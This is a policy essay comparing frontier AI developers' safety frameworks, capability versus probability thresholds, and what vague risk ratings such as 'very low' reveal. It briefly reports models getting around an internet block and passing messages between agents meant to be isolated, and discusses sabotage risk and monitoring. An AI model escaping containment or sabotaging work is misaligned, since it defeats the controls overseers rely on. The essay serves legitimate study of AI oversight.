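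The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July 2026 separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It recommends that developers make a "strong argument" at each level of ability that catastrophe will not become significantly more likely. It also requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report analyses the absolute risk that remains after safeguards, gives an overall assessment and explains whether the benefits justify the risks.

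None of this has to include a probability. Yet Anthropic (2026) introduced the reports in February as documents that "quantify risk across all our deployed models". The policy says that AI is changing too fast for Anthropic to specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, but it does not explain why the risk can remain unquantified. Two weeks before introducing the reports, Anthropic had written that ruling out one threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". This subjectivity is a reason to distrust a confident rating in words as much as one in numbers.

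Anthropic is more willing to put numbers on capabilities. One threshold for automated AI research is a doubling in the rate of progress. If computing power and the efficiency of training methods each normally triple in a year, their combined effect grows ninefold. Doubling that rate would fit two years' growth into one, an 81-fold increase (9²). But this threshold too depends on an unverifiable input, because Anthropic has to compare the observed rate with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and nobody can observe that expected rate once AI is doing much of the research.

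OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 also relies on capabilities. OpenAI does not release a model with "High" capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks, and for "Critical" capability the same condition applies during development. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This description does not cover how likely anyone is to use Astra for a damaging attack, and OpenAI gives no probability at which a risk counts as sufficiently minimized.

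Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in the version published in September 2025, comes a little closer to the language of risk analysis. It defines some critical capability levels by whether a model would add to expected harm on a severe scale, but it gives neither the probability nor the size of loss behind that expected harm. When a model reaches such a level, the company reviews a case that the risks have been made manageable before it releases the model externally.

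### OpenAI's safety cases

In September 2026 OpenAI called for written safety documentation before any company continues a training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its most advanced models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* defines safety cases as "comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk". OpenAI treats them as a goal it is working towards, and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity. This is the clearest explanation any of these companies gives for the limits of its assessments, though it is not specifically about probabilities.

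OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed on 18 November. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and again before release. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model. Research models run behind three barriers: a sandbox that restricts their permissions, a virtual machine, and a boundary that cuts the whole computing cluster off from the internet.

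Common-cause failures like those the reactor study underrated can undermine such an argument even if it leaves out probabilities. In July 2026, OpenAI's models used one internal software service both to pass messages between agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other and to reach the internet. A reviewer who knows only that there are three barriers cannot tell whether a single fault could disable all of them.

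Some of OpenAI's figures are easy to check. It can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. In an incident on 20 September, monitoring detected within 15 minutes that a model had got around the internet block, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. OpenAI now stops the work automatically once monitoring detects a breach. The largest remaining uncertainty is how often monitoring would miss a breach, which is much harder to measure than how quickly OpenAI can stop a model.

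### What a reader can recover from "very low"

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would contribute to a later catastrophe through sabotage. The report rated the risk as very low but not negligible. That wording alone gives almost no information about the probability. Anthropic reached nearly the same verdict on the less capable Claude Opus 4 in 2025, so readers cannot tell whether the risk rose tenfold in between.

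Anthropic's actions are somewhat more informative, by the same reasoning that turned a $2m safeguard into a minimum probability. Suppose that releasing the model brings the world $50bn of benefits, and that Anthropic released it because it thought the benefits exceeded the expected harm H. Then

p × H ≤ $50bn.

Suppose also that Anthropic spent $100m on safeguards that halved the original risk, and thought the money well spent. That judgment implies a minimum for the original risk, and at least half of that minimum remains after the safeguards. All these amounts are invented, because the company has published none of them.

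| Harm from a catastrophe | Lowest remaining risk | Highest remaining risk | Highest if 90% of the risk would exist anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 20 |
| $8,000 trillion (8 billion lives at $1m each) | 1 in 80 million | 1 in 160,000 | 1 in 16,000 |

The last column adjusts for the risk that competitors would create anyway. If other companies' models would create nine-tenths of the same risk without Claude, only the remaining tenth counts against the release. Anthropic's policy permits this kind of argument, but the company's board and an independent trust must approve the Risk Report if the argument plays a major role.

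The decision to release is therefore compatible with a risk of 1 in 20 or one in tens of millions, depending on assumptions the reader has to supply. If Anthropic was weighing its own revenue instead of benefits to the world, even these limits do not hold. The rating also describes the chance of sabotage that makes a catastrophe more likely, not the chance of the catastrophe itself. A 1 in 1,000 chance of sabotage that raises the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points adds a 1 in 10,000 risk of catastrophe, and "very low" could describe either number.

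Anthropic's policy says the argument that a model is unlikely to commit sabotage may at first rest mainly on the model's limited abilities. As models improve, the argument will probably need monitoring, restrictions on access and evidence that the model is not inclined to deceive. Readers can examine and dispute each of these without knowing the probability of sabotage, but they cannot work out how much the overall risk estimate should change if one of them is wrong.

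### Limits on risk and limits on capability

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer must add safeguards. A risk threshold is a limit on the probability of a stated harm, such as a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that a model contributes to $1bn of damage.

The best argument for risk thresholds is that companies keep changing the capability thresholds. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and one of them revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began rewriting its framework after Astra neared the Critical level. These revisions may well have made the rules stricter, since OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power it needs. But unless a company states how much risk it accepts,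 outsiders cannot check whether a new threshold allows more risk than the old one. A legislature can also debate whether a risk limit of 1 in 1,000 is too high, while a standard such as "sufficiently minimized" leaves that decision to the company.

In 2024 Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then base their decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. They considered risk thresholds better founded in principle, but thought AI risk estimates were too unreliable for companies to base release decisions on them directly.

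Suppose a regulator limits the yearly risk of a $1bn attack to L = 1 in 1,000, and analysts estimate that a model able to complete a certain set of hacking tasks would create a risk of r = 1 in 50 without safeguards. If safeguards stop a share s of the attacks, and the risk falls in proportion, the model meets the limit when

r × (1 − s) ≤ L, and therefore s ≥ 1 − L ÷ r = 95%.

The rule then requires developers to give any model that can complete those tasks safeguards that stop 95% of attacks. Testers can check both conditions. If the safeguards withstand 59 independent attempts in a row, the testers can be 95% confident that they stop at least 95% of attempts like those. Real attackers may find methods the testers did not try, so the test is an imperfect guide.

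The estimate of 1 in 50 still cannot be checked. If the true figure is 1 in 5, the safeguards should stop 99.5% of attacks, and testers would need to see them stop 598 in a row to show that they do. However, analysts would settle the estimate before any launch, and it would apply to every developer, so no company could adjust it to get its own model approved. The fixed multiplier suggested for bank capital has the same advantage. But people may forget where the 95% figure came from and keep using it after new evidence has changed the estimate behind it.

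Applying the risk threshold directly to each release would recreate the incentives in the Kansas laboratory case. A developer whose estimate was twice the limit could comply by lowering each of five multiplied inputs by 13%, since 0.87⁵ is about 0.5. No reviewer could show that any one of those inputs was wrong. A limit on each model can also permit a large total risk. If 40 models each carry an independent 1 in 1,000 yearly risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is 3.9%.

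Capability thresholds are not always easier to apply. Anthropic's 2023 policy included a safety margin for a sixfold increase in the effective computing power behind a model. A year later, Anthropic reported that its evaluations in one field had not been designed to establish that margin, and that its techniques could not predict it with confidence. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed that all developers stop at agreed thresholds until they can show adequate safeguards. It suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as one way to tell when a model reaches a threshold. Perplexity is easy to calculate but is a weak indicator of danger. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the company specified neither the first threshold nor the evidence needed to pass it.

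Anthropic objects to an absolute limit that binds only itself. It argues that if one careful company paused while others continued, the least careful would determine how fast AI develops. This argument benefits a company that wants to keep going, but it could still be correct. The argument does not count against a limit that a regulator imposes on everyone, and Anthropic itself recommends that third parties decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate.

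### Four uses of an estimate

People who argue about whether AI risk estimates are good enough often have different uses in mind. Suppose a developer estimates a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance that its model will cause a disaster, considers anything from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 plausible, and must stay below 1 in 500. It can buy one of two equally expensive safeguards, which would remove 60% and 30% of the risk. Now suppose that all its figures for the risk are ten times too low:

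| Use | Decision on the developer's figures | Correct decision if the risk is ten times higher |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking safeguards | Prefer the one that removes 60% | The same |
| Choosing what to measure | Study the risk, because the range includes values on both sides of the limit | The same |
| Setting a capability threshold | Models this capable need no extra safeguards | They need safeguards that remove 80% of the risk |
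| Approving a release | Release | Do not release without those safeguards |

The error doesn't change the ranking of the safeguards because it affects both equally. A mistake about the safeguards themselves would change it, for example if the developer had guessed the 60% and the true figure was 20%. The decision to study the risk also still holds, because the range is wide. An overconfident developer who gave a range of 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 600 would see no reason to investigate.

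A badly set capability threshold is wrong for every model it covers, but regulators can correct it as evidence from tests and incidents accumulates. A mistaken release may be harder to reverse. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but not one whose files people have already downloaded.

A rough estimate can still support a release if it is far enough below the limit. For the risk to be below 1 in 500 even if the developer's estimate is ten times too low, that estimate would have to be below 1 in 5,000. The NRC relies on the same kind of margin when it compares an uncertain reactor estimate with its safety goal. If a model is closer to the limit, the developer has to base the decision on the tests of the model's abilities and safeguards, or wait for better evidence.
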